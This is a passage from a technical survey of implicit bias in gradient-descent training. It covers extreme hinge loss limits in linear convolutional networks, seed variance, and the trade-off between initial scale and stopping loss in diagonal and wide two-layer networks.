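The test error also varies between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. Thirty draws typically cover 26 different pixels, and the classifier has an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the other 74.

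### The extreme hinge loss and its limit

Wu and colleagues removed the cut-off from the hinge loss. Their extreme hinge loss, $-y f(x)$, has the same gradient as the hinge loss below margin 1, but the gradient is not set to zero above that margin. The loss falls towards minus infinity as training continues.

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, had already studied the same loss with a constant 1 added. They called it the "unhinged" loss and valued it for its robustness to randomly flipped labels. For a one-layer classifier its gradient is constant, so the weights keep moving in the direction of the average of $y_i x_i$, which is the difference between the two class means, each weighted by the fraction of examples in its class.

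For the convolutional model, let $A_x$ be the $d \times k$ matrix with entries $x_{i+j-1}$, so that $f(x) = b^\top A_x a$. Averaging over the training set gives

$$M = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n y_i A_{x_i}, \qquad L = -\,b^\top M a.$$

Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ adds $\eta M^\top b$ to $a$ and $\eta M a$ to $b$. To solve this, write $M$ in its singular value decomposition $M = \sum_j \sigma_j u_j v_j^\top$. The right singular vectors $v_j$ have unit length and are mutually orthogonal, as are the left singular vectors $u_j$, and $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. Let $p_j = v_j \cdot a$ and $q_j = u_j \cdot b$ be the components of the two layers along the $j$-th pair. Each step then does

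$$p_j \leftarrow p_j + \eta\sigma_j q_j, \qquad q_j \leftarrow q_j + \eta\sigma_j p_j.$$

The sum $p_j + q_j$ therefore grows by a factor of $1 + \eta\sigma_j$ per step, while the difference $p_j - q_j$ changes by a factor of $1 - \eta\sigma_j$. The part of $b$ outside the span of the $u_j$ stays fixed.

The pair with the largest singular value grows fastest and eventually dominates. If $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2$, then for almost every seed the filter and output layer align with $v_1$ and $u_1$, or with $-v_1$ and $-u_1$. Both cases give the same output because the two minus signs cancel.

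When the largest singular values tie, the limit is a mixture of the corresponding pairs of singular vectors, and the starting point determines which mixture. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) analysed a multi-class example with the same kind of loss in *On the Dynamics Under the Unhinged Loss and Beyond*. They treated the inputs to the last layer as free variables, which makes the classes interchangeable and the top singular values equal.

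The limit need not be a maximum-margin direction, because every example enters $M$ with the same weight however large its margin already is. Take five pixels, a filter of width 2 and one training example at each of pixels 2, 3 and 4. The top singular vectors are proportional to $v_1 = (1,1)$ and $u_1 = (1,2,2,1,0)$, which gives pixel weights $\beta \propto (1,3,4,3,1)$, so the middle example has a larger margin than the other two. In the same network, the weights with the largest normalised margin make all three margins equal and give $\beta \propto (1,2,2,2,1)$. Without the convolution, the maximum-margin direction is $(0,1,1,1,0)$.

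### How the limit classifies unseen pixels

In the five-pixel example, the limit has positive weights on pixels 1 and 5, which never appeared in training. In general, all entries of $M$ are non-negative in the classification task. Suppose that $M^\top M$, a $k \times k$ matrix, is primitive, meaning that some power of it has only positive entries. Then, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, $v_1$ is unique and all its entries have the same sign. The entries of $u_1$ share that sign wherever the filter overlaps a training pixel and are zero elsewhere. So $\beta_l$ is positive for every pixel within $k-1$ places of a training pixel, and one training example gives positive weights to up to $2k-1$ pixels instead of one.

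Wu and colleagues used this to bound the expected test error at the limit by

$$\Pr(M^\top M \text{ is not primitive}) \;+\; \tfrac12 \Pr(\text{no training pixel within } k-1 \text{ of a random test pixel}).$$

Away from the edges of the image, the second term is

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{d-2k+1}{d}\right)^n = \tfrac12(0.91)^{30} \approx 3\%,$$

compared with 37% for the one-layer model. The first term is hard to calculate exactly, but Wu and colleagues found a simple condition that rules the bad event out. $M^\top M$ is primitive whenever two training pixels are neighbours, provided that the right-hand one is at position $k$ or later. With 30 examples on 100 pixels, the chance of having no such pair is below 0.1%, so omitting the first term does little harm.

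The omission would matter with few examples. At $n = 10$, the chance of having no such pair is about 40%, and the second term adds another 19%, so the guarantee is worse than the one-layer model's actual error of 45%.

When there are enough examples for the second term to dominate, the convolutional model needs about $\frac{d}{2k-1}\log\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$ examples to reach error $\varepsilon$. The one-layer model needs about $d \log\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}$, which is nine times as many for $k = 5$.

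The advantage disappears if the training pixels are too sparse. Wu and colleagues proved that when they are all at least $2k$ apart, and none is among the first $k-1$, all the singular values of $M$ are equal. The filter then keeps its random starting direction, because no training pixels are close enough together to bring its entries into agreement. The weight on an unseen pixel near a training pixel has a sign that depends on products of the filter's random entries, and that sign is wrong half the time.

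The convolutional model also beat the one-layer model when the label depended on whether the nonzero pixel was at an odd or an even position. In this case, the learned filter had alternating signs. The network therefore learns how the labels of neighbouring pixels are related from the training data, rather than being inherently biased toward assigning them the same label.

*Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) later gave stronger evidence that convolution helps with noisier images. It considers images made of $P$ patches with $Q$ numbers each, where one random patch contains a signal and the rest contain noise. At a fixed noise level and up to logarithmic factors, a convolutional network needs at most on the order of $P + Q$ examples, a network with a separate filter for each patch needs at least on the order of $PQ$, and a fully connected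 network needs at least on the order of $P^2Q$. The lower bounds cover gradient descent and other training methods with the same symmetries. However, the convolutional network has far fewer weights than the other two, so this comparison does not hold capacity fixed, unlike the one by Wu and colleagues.

### How the seed survives until the stopping point

The extreme hinge limit is the same for almost every seed, but a run on the ordinary hinge loss stops before reaching it. How much of the starting point remains depends on the two largest singular values. With $\sigma_1 = 1$, $\sigma_2 = 0.8$ and a step size of 0.1, the wanted component grows by a factor of 1.10 per step and the unwanted one by 1.08. Their ratio shrinks by a factor of

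$$\frac{1.08}{1.10} \approx 0.98$$

per step, and after 100 steps it is at 16% of its starting value.

That is much faster than the $1/\log t$ convergence of logistic regression, because the extreme hinge gradient does not shrink as the model fits the data. But 100 steps may be too few for some seeds. If the unwanted component starts five times as large as the wanted one, it is still 80% as large when the run ends. If the filter is initialized from a Gaussian and the output layer at zero, about one seed in eight starts with a ratio of at least five.

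The size of the starting weights determines how many steps training takes before it stops. Suppose the run ends when the wanted component has grown to 1 in both layers. Starting from 0.01 takes about 56 steps and leaves the ratio at 36% of its starting value. Starting from 0.0001 takes about 104 steps and leaves it at 15%. Smaller starting weights therefore bring the run closer to the limit, but the remaining fraction falls only as the 0.19th power of the starting size.

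Two runs on five pixels show how this changes predictions. Let the filter have width 2, put the training examples at pixels 2 and 3, and start the output layer at zero. The limit is $\beta \propto (1,3,3,1,0)$, which classifies pixels 1 and 4 correctly. Gradient flow on the ordinary hinge loss gives the following weights when the loss reaches zero:

| Filter at the start | Time at zero loss | Pixel 1 (unseen) | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 (unseen) |
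|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.2,\ 0.1)$ | 2.7 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.34 |
| $(0.2,\ -0.1)$ | 3.9 | $-0.11$ | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.10 |

Both runs fit the training data, but the second misclassifies pixel 1. Under the extreme hinge loss, the second run would have corrected this error at about time 4.5, shortly after it stopped under the ordinary hinge loss.

### One hundred starts on one training set

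To look for this effect, Wu and colleagues trained the convolutional model on a fixed set of 30 examples from the classification task, using 100 random starts for each loss. With the ordinary hinge loss, test accuracy stopped changing once the training loss reached zero, at a level that varied by seed. With the extreme hinge loss, test accuracy kept changing after the model had fitted the training data, and the runs converged to the accuracy of the singular-vector limit, some much sooner than others.

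After 150 steps, the seeds that did well on one loss also tended to do well on the other. Wu and colleagues found the same strong correlation in the two control tasks. They concluded that the spread under the ordinary hinge loss comes from differences in how close each seed is to the limit when training stops.

Part of that correlation is automatic, because from the same start the two losses produce identical steps until the first example reaches margin 1. A seed that is ahead under one loss has therefore usually been ahead under the other for most of the run. The convergence of the extreme hinge runs is better evidence, because it shows that runs from different seeds were approaching the same limit. A second comparison, over many random training sets, supports the same conclusion. Accuracy at the limit, which depends only on the training set, varied much less than accuracy at the point where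 the hinge runs stopped. For the classification and first-person tasks, accuracy at the limit was roughly an upper bound on the accuracy of a hinge run, and good seeds came close to it.

These experiments used a single small linear model and measured accuracy rather than the angle between the weights and the singular vectors. Wide non-linear networks trained to zero hinge loss have additional sources of seed variance.

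### When the limit is worse than stopping

In the third-person task, the limit had better test accuracy than the ordinary hinge runs with few training examples, but worse accuracy with many. Wu and colleagues' explanation for the reversal is that the limit may not separate the training set.

Their example has four pixels, a filter of width 1 and three training inputs, all labelled $+1$:

$$x_1 = (-1, 1, 0, 0), \qquad x_2 = (0, -1, 1, 0), \qquad x_3 = (0, 0, -1, 1).$$

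The average is $(-\tfrac13, 0, 0, \tfrac13)$, because pixels 2 and 3 each appear once as the target and once as the arm. The limit therefore puts no weight on them, and its output on $x_2$ is zero. Training longer on the extreme hinge loss does not fix this.

With the ordinary hinge loss, a one-layer classifier that starts from zero first moves to $(-1, 0, 0, 1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_3$ reach margin 1 and drop out of the gradient. After that, $x_2$ drives the change, and $x_1$ and $x_3$ contribute only enough to keep their margins at 1. Gradient flow ends at $(-1.5, -0.5, 0.5, 1.5)$, where all three examples have margin 1.

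Under the hinge loss, examples stop contributing to the gradient one at a time, and the remaining ones redirect the weights, so training departs from the extreme hinge path before it halts. This makes little difference in the classification task, since raising the weight of one pixel does not reduce the margin at another. In the third-person task, examples share pixels with opposite signs, and a direction that suits the average example may be wrong for many individual ones.

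The filter can improve even while the fit to the training set gets worse. On the third-person task with the extreme hinge loss, test accuracy was still rising after training accuracy had begun to fall. Wu and colleagues suggest that examples help shape the filter as long as they contribute to the gradient. They conjecture that weight decay helps ordinary networks partly by keeping margins small, so that more examples keep contributing. They did not test this on real datasets, and they advise against using the extreme hinge loss in practice because it can fail to fit the training data.

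### The same networks under logistic and exponential losses

Wu and colleagues also tried the logistic loss and found results similar to those for the hinge. One reason to expect this, at least early in training, is that the logistic gradient at margin zero is half the size of the extreme hinge gradient and changes little until the margins are appreciable. Logistic training from small starting weights therefore begins as extreme hinge training at half speed.

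Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a general version for homogeneous models of order 2, which include this one. They considered the correlation between labels and outputs,

$$\sum_i y_i f(x_i; w), \qquad \|w\| = 1.$$

If the starting weights are small enough, then while they are still small they either point close to a KKT point of maximising this correlation or have shrunk to almost nothing relative to their starting size. For the convolutional model, the maximum is at the top singular pair of $M$. In one of Kumar and Haupt's experiments, a network of 20 squared-ReLU units started with weights of about $10^{-5}$, and the direction of every unit settled while the loss had barely changed. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (2024) gives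 a similar result for deeper networks. With starting weights of size $\delta$ and a model of order $D > 2$, this early alignment takes longer by a factor of $1/\delta^{D-2}$.

Training with logistic loss from a tiny initialization can thus approach two directions in turn. In the example with training pixels 2, 3 and 4, the weights first turn towards $\beta \propto (1,3,4,3,1)$. Once the margins are large, the middle example contributes less to the gradient than the other two, and the weights start to drift towards $(1,2,2,2,1)$.

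For exponential loss, the late limit also consists of singular vectors, but of a different matrix. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, showed that the two layers converge in direction to a singular pair of the data matrix with each example weighted by its share of the gradient late in training. Those shares emerge only during training, so the limit cannot be determined from the data beforehand, and the theorem does not specify which singular pair it is. The theorem assumes that the loss falls below 1 and that the gradient with respect to $\beta$ converges in direction.

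Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, had found more explicit limits for two kinds of linear network. They considered the smallest possible squared length of all the weights in a network that represents a given $\beta$. For a fully connected linear network with $L$ layers, this minimum is $L\|\beta\|^{2/L}$. It increases with $\|\beta\|$ at any depth, so the $\beta$ with margin 1 that minimizes it is always the Euclidean maximum-margin solution. This is consistent with the observation by Wu and colleagues that a fully connected layer gave no advantage.

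The answer changes if the first layer is a convolution whose filter is as wide as the image and wraps around its edges. Let $\hat\beta$ be the Fourier transform of $\beta$, which expresses the pixel weights as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The transform turns convolution into multiplication, so up to complex conjugation each frequency satisfies $\hat\beta_s = \hat a_s \hat b_s$. The cheapest way to write a number $c$ as a product of two factors is to give both the size $\sqrt{|c|}$, at a cost of $2|c|$. Adding up the frequencies gives

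$$\min\left(\|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2\right) = 2\sum_s |\hat\beta_s|.$$

A sum of absolute values favours solutions with few nonzero terms, so the limit is sparse in the frequency domain. With $L$ layers, the penalty per frequency is $L|\hat\beta_s|^{2/L}$, which favours sparsity even more strongly. The problem is then no longer convex, and the theorem guarantees only a stationary point.

If all pixel weights are equal, only frequency zero is present, and no $\beta$ with a lower penalty reaches margin 1 on even a single pixel. Two neighbouring training pixels are enough to make this solution unique, since every other wave differs between them. At its limit, a two-layer network with a full-width filter would therefore classify all $2d$ inputs correctly after training on two neighbouring pixels.

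The table compares the limits for training pixels 2, 3 and 4 out of five. The third row applies if training finds the network's largest normalised margin.

| Network | Loss | Limit of the pixel weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | Exponential | $(0,1,1,1,0)$ |
| Convolution, width 2 | Extreme hinge | $(1,3,4,3,1)$ |
| Convolution, width 2 | Exponential | $(1,2,2,2,1)$ |
| Convolution, full width, wrapping | Exponential | $(1,1,1,1,1)$ |

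Gunasekar and colleagues assumed that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. Yun and colleagues later proved that the loss goes to zero for suitable starting weights, and they no longer assumed that the weights converge in direction, but they still assumed that the gradients do.

Real filters are much narrower than the image, and Gunasekar and colleagues left that case open. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, worked out how the cost depends on the width. A filter of width 1 gives the Euclidean norm again. For width 2 the cost is

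$$2\sqrt{d}\;\sqrt{\inf_{-1 < c < 1}\; \sum_{s=0}^{d-1} \frac{|\hat\beta_s|^2}{1 + c\cos(2\pi s/d)}}.$$

The constant $c$ is positive when the two filter weights have the same sign, so low frequencies are penalized less, and negative when they have opposite signs, so high frequencies are penalized less. The choice of weights with the smallest penalty depends on $\beta$, and therefore on the data. This matches the filters that Wu and colleagues observed, which had equal signs when neighbouring pixels shared a label and alternating signs when the label depended on odd and even positions. For images with a single channel, the penalty depends on the filter's width but not on the number of filters used in parallel.

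## Diagonal linear networks: initial scale against stopping loss

In the convolutional example, smaller starting weights brought a run closer to its limit before the hinge loss reached zero. With an exponential-tailed loss, the experimenter also chooses when to stop, so where a run ends up depends on both the size of the starting weights and the loss at which training stops. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues worked out this trade-off for diagonal linear networks in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020). These networks are simple enough to analyse almost completely, yet they have both a kernel regime and a rich regime.

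### The network

A diagonal network of depth $D$ computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^d \left(u_{+,j}^D - u_{-,j}^D\right) x_j.$$

A diagonal linear network of order $D$ has $D$ layers without nonlinearities. Each unit feeds only one unit in the next layer, so the input coordinates never mix before the output. All layers start with the same weights and stay equal during training, so one copy of $u_+$ and $u_-$ is enough. The model is still a linear classifier, with weight $w_j = u_{+,j}^D - u_{-,j}^D$ on coordinate $j$.

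Every entry of $u_+$ and $u_-$ starts at $\alpha$, so the two powers cancel and $w = 0$ initially for any $\alpha$. Training is gradient flow on the exponential loss averaged over $n$ examples, and it stops when the loss reaches $\varepsilon$.

For $D = 2$ the weights follow

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = 4\sqrt{w_j^2 + 4\alpha^4}\; g_j, \qquad g = \frac1n \sum_i e^{-y_i w \cdot x_i}\, y_i x_i.$$

Apart from the factor 4, this is the earlier mirror flow with hyperbolic entropy and $\lambda = 4\alpha^4$. While $|w_j|$ is much smaller than $\alpha^2$, each weight changes at a rate of about $8\alpha^2 g_j$, as in ordinary logistic regression sped up by a constant factor. Large weights grow noticeably faster only once $|w_j|$ is at least comparable to $\alpha^2$.

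### Two theorems with different answers

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach proved in 2019 that if a homogeneous model starts with output zero, its outputs up to any fixed training time $T$ approach those of a linear model with fixed features as the scale $\alpha$ of its starting weights goes to infinity. The linear model converges to a Euclidean maximum-margin direction, so taking $\alpha \to \infty$ first and then $t \to \infty$ gives the $\ell_2$ solution.

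Lyu and Li's theorem for homogeneous models, however, implies that training forever from any fixed $\alpha$ leads to a KKT point of the margin problem in the weights $u$. Among the weights $u$ that produce a given $w$, the smallest squared length is $\sum_j |w_j|^{2/D}$, so the late limit favours a large $\ell_{2/D}$ margin. For $D = 2$ this is the $\ell_1$ margin, which favours classifiers that use few inputs. The preference is the same if $\alpha$ is taken to infinity after training time.

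Both theorems can hold because they describe different phases of training. At a fixed time $T$, the loss is roughly proportional to $\alpha^{-(2D-2)}$, so $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ grows only like $\log \alpha$ and the outputs stay much smaller than $\alpha^D$. The second theorem applies once the outputs are much larger than $\alpha^D$, however large that is. With squared loss there is no such conflict, because training ends at finite outputs and the match with the linear model holds uniformly over all times.

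### Where the kernel regime ends

A rough estimate locates the boundary. To reach loss $\varepsilon$, the outputs must grow to about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Moving the weights from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + \delta$ changes the output by about $D\alpha^{D-1}\delta$, ignoring constants that depend on the data. The relative change in the weights is therefore

$$\frac{\delta}{\alpha} \approx \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{D\,\alpha^D}.$$

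The features stay almost fixed only while this ratio is small. Moroshko and colleagues proved that the boundary is indeed at $\varepsilon = \exp(-\Theta(\alpha^D))$, where $\Theta(\alpha^D)$ means a quantity of the same order as $\alpha^D$. They let $\alpha \to \infty$ and $\varepsilon \to 0$ together:

| Behaviour of $\alpha^D / \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | Solution at the stopping point |
|---|---|
| Grows without bound | Largest $\ell_2$ margin |
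| Tends to a constant $\mu > 0$ | Smallest penalty $Q_\mu(w)$ with margin at least 1 |
| Tends to zero | Largest $\ell_1$ margin |

The first row holds for any separable dataset. The other two need a condition on the support vectors, discussed below.

For $D = 2$ the intermediate penalty is

$$Q_\mu(w) = \sum_j q\!\left(\frac{w_j}{\mu}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac z2.$$

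Near zero, $q(z)$ is about $z^2/4$, so a large $\mu$ gives the $\ell_2$ solution. For large $z$ it grows like $|z|\log|z|$, which is close enough to a multiple of $|z|$ that a tiny $\mu$ gives the $\ell_1$ solution. Woodworth and colleagues found the same penalty in 2020 for regression with squared loss, where $\mu = \alpha^D$. There $\mu$ depends only on the initial scale because the targets fix the size of the outputs, whereas in classification the outputs keep growing during training and the initial scale becomes smaller relative to them.

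A single training example at $(2, 1)$ with label $+1$ shows the whole transition. For $D = 2$, gradient flow gives

$$w_1 = 2\alpha^2 \sinh 2s, \qquad w_2 = 2\alpha^2 \sinh s, \qquad \frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{1}{2\cosh s},$$

where $s$ rises from 0 to infinity during training. The direction starts at the $\ell_2$ solution $(2,1)$ and turns towards the $\ell_1$ solution $(1,0)$, which is 26.6 degrees away. Setting $2w_1 + w_2 = \log(1/\varepsilon)$ shows that the direction depends only on $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\alpha^2$. The new input $(1, -2.5)$ gets the label $-1$ from the $\ell_2$ solution and $+1$ from the $\ell_1$ solution. Its label changes when $\log(1/\varepsilon) = 9\alpha^2$.

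| $\alpha$ | Angle to the $\ell_1$ limit at loss $10^{-6}$ | Loss at which the label of $(1,-2.5)$ changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2° | 0.91 |
| 1 | 19° | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 10 | 26.6° | $10^{-391}$ |
| 100 | 26.6° | about $10^{-39{,}000}$ |

### Three points in three dimensions

Moroshko and colleagues simulated networks of depth 2 on datasets of three points and plotted the direction of $w$ on a sphere. In the simplest dataset, the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ solutions differ but have the same support vectors. Every run first moved towards the average of the signed examples, which already separated the data. With $\alpha = 100$ or $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the direction then went to the $\ell_2$ solution, followed the minimisers of $Q_\mu$ as $\mu$ fell, and ended at the $\ell_1$ solution. With small $\alpha$, it moved more directly towards the $\ell_1$ solution and did not come near the $\ell_2$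 solution.

They marked the point with $\mu = 0.5$ as just outside the kernel regime and the point with $\mu = 0.001$ as close to the $\ell_1$ limit. Since $\varepsilon = \exp(-\alpha^2/\mu)$, the losses follow directly:

| $\alpha$ | Just outside the kernel regime | Close to the $\ell_1$ limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | $10^{-434}$ |
| 100 | about $10^{-8700}$ | about $10^{-4{,}000{,}000}$ |

The smallest positive number in standard 64-bit arithmetic is about $5 \times 10^{-324}$, so a program that computes the exponential loss directly would round both the loss and its gradient to zero once every margin exceeded about 745. Even at $\alpha = 1$, this happens before the run gets close to the limit. Running time is a worse obstacle, because the loss under plain gradient descent falls at roughly $1/t$.

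Normalised gradient descent, which divides each step by the loss, avoids both problems. Write $m_i$ for the margin on example $i$ and $m_{\min}$ for the smallest margin. The normalised gradient with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{\nabla_w L}{L} = -\,\frac{\sum_i e^{-(m_i - m_{\min})}\, y_i x_i}{\sum_i e^{-(m_i - m_{\min})}}.$$

Subtracting $m_{\min}$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the ratio is exact. The largest exponential in each sum is now 1, however small the loss is. The chain rule then gives the steps for $u_+$ and $u_-$. The program stores only the weights, not the loss, and the weights stay moderate in size. A loss of $10^{-8700}$ corresponds to a margin of about 20,000, which requires weights $u$ of only a few hundred if the inputs have length around 1. With small enough steps, the simulation follows the same path as gradient flow, so it shows where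 ordinary training would go if it could continue.

### When the nearest examples change

The results for the intermediate penalty and the $\ell_1$ limit require stable support vectors. Any example that ends up farther from the boundary than the nearest ones must have had a margin that exceeded the smallest margin by at least a fixed factor from some point in the kernel regime onward.

The reason is that the network accumulates its past gradients. For $D = 2$,

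$$w_j(t) = 2\alpha^2 \sinh\big(4G_j(t)\big), \qquad G(t) = \int_0^t g(s)\,ds.$$

The vector $G$ is a combination of signed training examples whose coefficients can only grow. At a minimiser of $Q_\mu$, the corresponding combination contains only support vectors. If an example is a support vector at the $\ell_2$ solution but not later, its earlier contribution remains in $G$ and moves $w$ off the path of minimisers.

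In one of the three-point datasets, the support vectors do change. The run with large $\alpha$ followed the path until $\mu$ was about 0.04, where the path has a kink, and then left it. Runs with larger $\alpha$ seemed to stay on the path a little longer. Moroshko and colleagues left open whether a run with a huge $\alpha$ would stay on it throughout.

For $D = 2$, $G$ grows without bound, so the old contributions eventually become negligible. For $D > 2$, the weights become infinite as $\alpha^{D-2}D(D-2)\,G_j$ approaches $1$ or $-1$, so $G$ stays bounded and early contributions always remain a significant part of it. The same boundedness limits the general theorem for mirror flow in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data* (Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion, 2024). The theorem recovers the $\ell_1$ limit at depth 2, but it assumes that the gradient of the potential grows without bound,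 which is false for deeper diagonal networks. Applying its formula anyway would give the $\ell_1$ margin at every depth, whereas the true limit is a KKT point of the $\ell_{2/D}$ problem.

The two can be different classifiers. In simulations at depth 3, runs with large $\alpha$ went to the $\ell_2$ solution, stayed near the path of $Q_\mu$ for a while, and then turned towards the $\ell_{2/3}$ solution. The $\ell_{2/3}$ problem is not convex, and in one dataset the runs with small $\alpha$ ended at a local optimum instead. On ten random points in ten dimensions there were many local optima, and $\alpha$ determined which one a run reached.

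Even at depth 2, the initialization can affect the final limit if several classifiers share the largest $\ell_1$ margin. On one such dataset, runs with large $\alpha$ reached the one of these classifiers with the smallest Euclidean norm, and runs with small $\alpha$ reached the one with the largest.

### The effect of depth

Depth can make the $\ell_1$ limit easier to approach. To get within a relative distance $\delta$ of it, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ must be about $\alpha^2 e^{1/\delta}$ at depth 2, but only $\alpha^D$ times a power of $1/\delta$ at greater depth. The single example $(2,1)$ shows the size of the difference. At depth 2 both weights grow without bound, while at greater depth $w_2$ levels off and $w_1$ keeps growing. With $\alpha = 1$, getting within 5 degrees of $(1,0)$ takes the following loss:

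| Depth | Loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | $2 \times 10^{-117}$ |
| 3 | $3 \times 10^{-34}$ |
| 10 | $5 \times 10^{-16}$ |

This comparison depends on $\alpha^D$ being equal at every depth. If $\alpha$ is instead fixed at 2, $\alpha^D$ is 4 at depth 2 and 1,024 at depth 10, and the required losses become about $10^{-466}$ and $10^{-15{,}700}$. A deeper network is then much harder to get out of the kernel regime.

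Moroshko and colleagues saw the benefit of depth in simulations at depths 2, 3 and 10 with $\alpha^D$ fixed at 0.1 or 1. They also found that the $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ needed to bring the $\ell_1$ norm within 5% of its minimum was proportional to $\alpha^D$, even for small $\alpha$, where their theorems do not apply.

Reducing $\alpha$ can help: in one dataset, a run with $\alpha = 0.001$ was close to the $\ell_1$ direction when its loss was still about 0.9. But it also slows early training, especially in a deep network, because the run starts near $u = 0$, where all the gradients vanish.

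### Infinitely wide two-layer networks

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, found a similar pair of limits in networks that learn non-linear features. Their model averages the outputs of $m$ hidden units, with $m \to \infty$. Two norms measure the size of the function that the network computes:

- The variation norm, written $\mathcal F_1$, adds up the sizes of the units' contributions and takes the cheapest way to build the function. Like the $\ell_1$ norm, it favours functions built from few kinds of unit.
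- The kernel norm, written $\mathcal F_2$, keeps the hidden units fixed in random directions and measures the root mean square of their output coefficients. Like the $\ell_2$ norm, it spreads the work over all of them.

Training both layers leads to the largest $\mathcal F_1$ margin, and training only the output layer leads to the largest $\mathcal F_2$ margin. The first result is stronger than the KKT guarantee for finite networks because it gives the global optimum. The first result assumes that the initial units cover every direction, which rules out the earlier two-unit example where an inactive unit never moved. It also assumes that the relative gradient weights of the examples converge and that the distribution of the units converges once their total size is scaled to 1.

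The theorem requires smooth units, such as squared ReLU. For ordinary ReLU, Chizat and Bach give a partial result under an extra assumption they call "arguably too strong". They do not provide a convergence rate for training both layers, even at infinite width.

The difference between the norms matters when the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. Suppose all inputs have length at most $R$, and some projection onto $r$ dimensions keeps the two classes at least $\Delta$ apart. For $n$ training examples, the main term of their bound on the test error is

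$$\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{R}{\Delta}\right)^{p},$$

where $p$ is slightly above $(r+3)/2$ for the $\mathcal F_1$ solution and slightly above $(d+3)/2$ for the $\mathcal F_2$ solution. With two relevant directions out of 15, the exponents are about 2.5 and 9. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the kernel solution does worse. In experiments with 1,000 ReLU units on data of this type, however, training both layers did give lower test error in high dimensions.

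Chizat and Bach trained a ReLU network on two-dimensional data with a small initial step, drawing the initial weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 40. The classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for the tangent kernel, whose fixed features are the network's gradients at the start, and later moved to the $\mathcal F_1$ solution. The network has order 2, so the rough estimate for diagonal networks would put the transition at $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ on the order of $40^2 = 1{,}600$, or a loss near $10^{-700}$. Constants that depend on the data could change that exponent considerably.

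### Later work on the path between the regimes

Recent results describe the training path most precisely for regression. *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) shows that a diagonal linear network trained from a small initialization closely follows the path of lasso solutions, which minimize squared error plus an $\ell_1$ penalty. Training time corresponds to the inverse of the penalty's strength, so stopping earlier is like choosing a stronger penalty. The match is exact if the lasso path satisfies a monotonicity condition, and approximate otherwise.

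Two runs with the same $\alpha$ but different step sizes can also reach different solutions. *Mind the Drift* (2026) restates a 2023 result of Even and colleagues that gradient descent with finite steps behaves as if it had started at a different scale, with $\alpha^2$ replaced by $\alpha^2 e^{-c}$, where $c$ accumulates over the run.

For classification, Jacobs and Montúfar extended the trade-off to non-linear homogeneous networks trained with mirror flow. With hyperbolic entropy and $N$ weights, the time after which they can guarantee that the penalty resembles its $\ell_1$ limit is of order

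$$\exp\!\left((\sqrt\lambda\, N)^D\right).$$

For a linear model with 100 weights and $\lambda = 1$, that is about $10^{43}$. They suggest $\lambda = 1/N^2$, which makes the exponent a constant. They also trained an image classifier with a potential whose late limit is the $\ell_{10}$ margin. When $\lambda$ was large, its weights had much the same distribution as after ordinary gradient descent. They leave the effect of early stopping open.

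*Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) shows a similar delay in a ReLU network with 100 hidden units and five inputs. With a large initialization, the learned features still had full rank long after the network fitted the data at around 1,000 epochs. With a small initialization, the rank fell before then. Training included slight weight decay, so implicit bias may not explain all of the later change.

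Weight decay may also make the change more abrupt. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that large initialisation with small weight decay can produce a sudden, late jump in test accuracy, and notes that the transition may be less sharp when margin maximisation drives it instead. The $(2,1)$ example is consistent with this, since the diagonal network turns only gradually towards its limit.

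### Ordinary stopping losses

As the loss falls from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ only rises from about 5 to 14. A diagonal network that stops in this range is near the $\ell_2$ solution if $\alpha^D$ is in the hundreds, and near the rich limit if $\alpha^D$ is a small fraction of 1. For values of $\alpha^D$ in between, neither limit describes the network well. Woodworth and colleagues found that making a network $k$ times wider has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by $\sqrt k$, so width also affects which limit the network is closer to.

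Seeds can also differ in how large each starting weight is. For the single example $(2,1)$ at depth 2, if each coordinate $j$ starts at its own scale $\alpha_j$, then $w_j$ is proportional to $\alpha_j^2 x_j$ in the kernel regime, so the solution's direction depends on the random scales. Two seeds with starting scales $(8, 12)$ and $(12, 8)$ give directions 36 degrees apart at a loss of $10^{-6}$. Both runs have the same limit direction, $(1,0)$, but they are still 11 degrees apart at a loss of $10^{-4343}$.

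In the infinitely wide networks of Chizat and Bach, this kind of seed variance disappears. As the width grows, the outputs at any fixed time converge to values that depend on the distribution of the starting weights but not on the particular draw. The scale of that distribution still affects the outputs, so training can give the same classifier for every seed and still stop far from the limit that longer training would approach.

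## Noisy high-dimensional logistic regression

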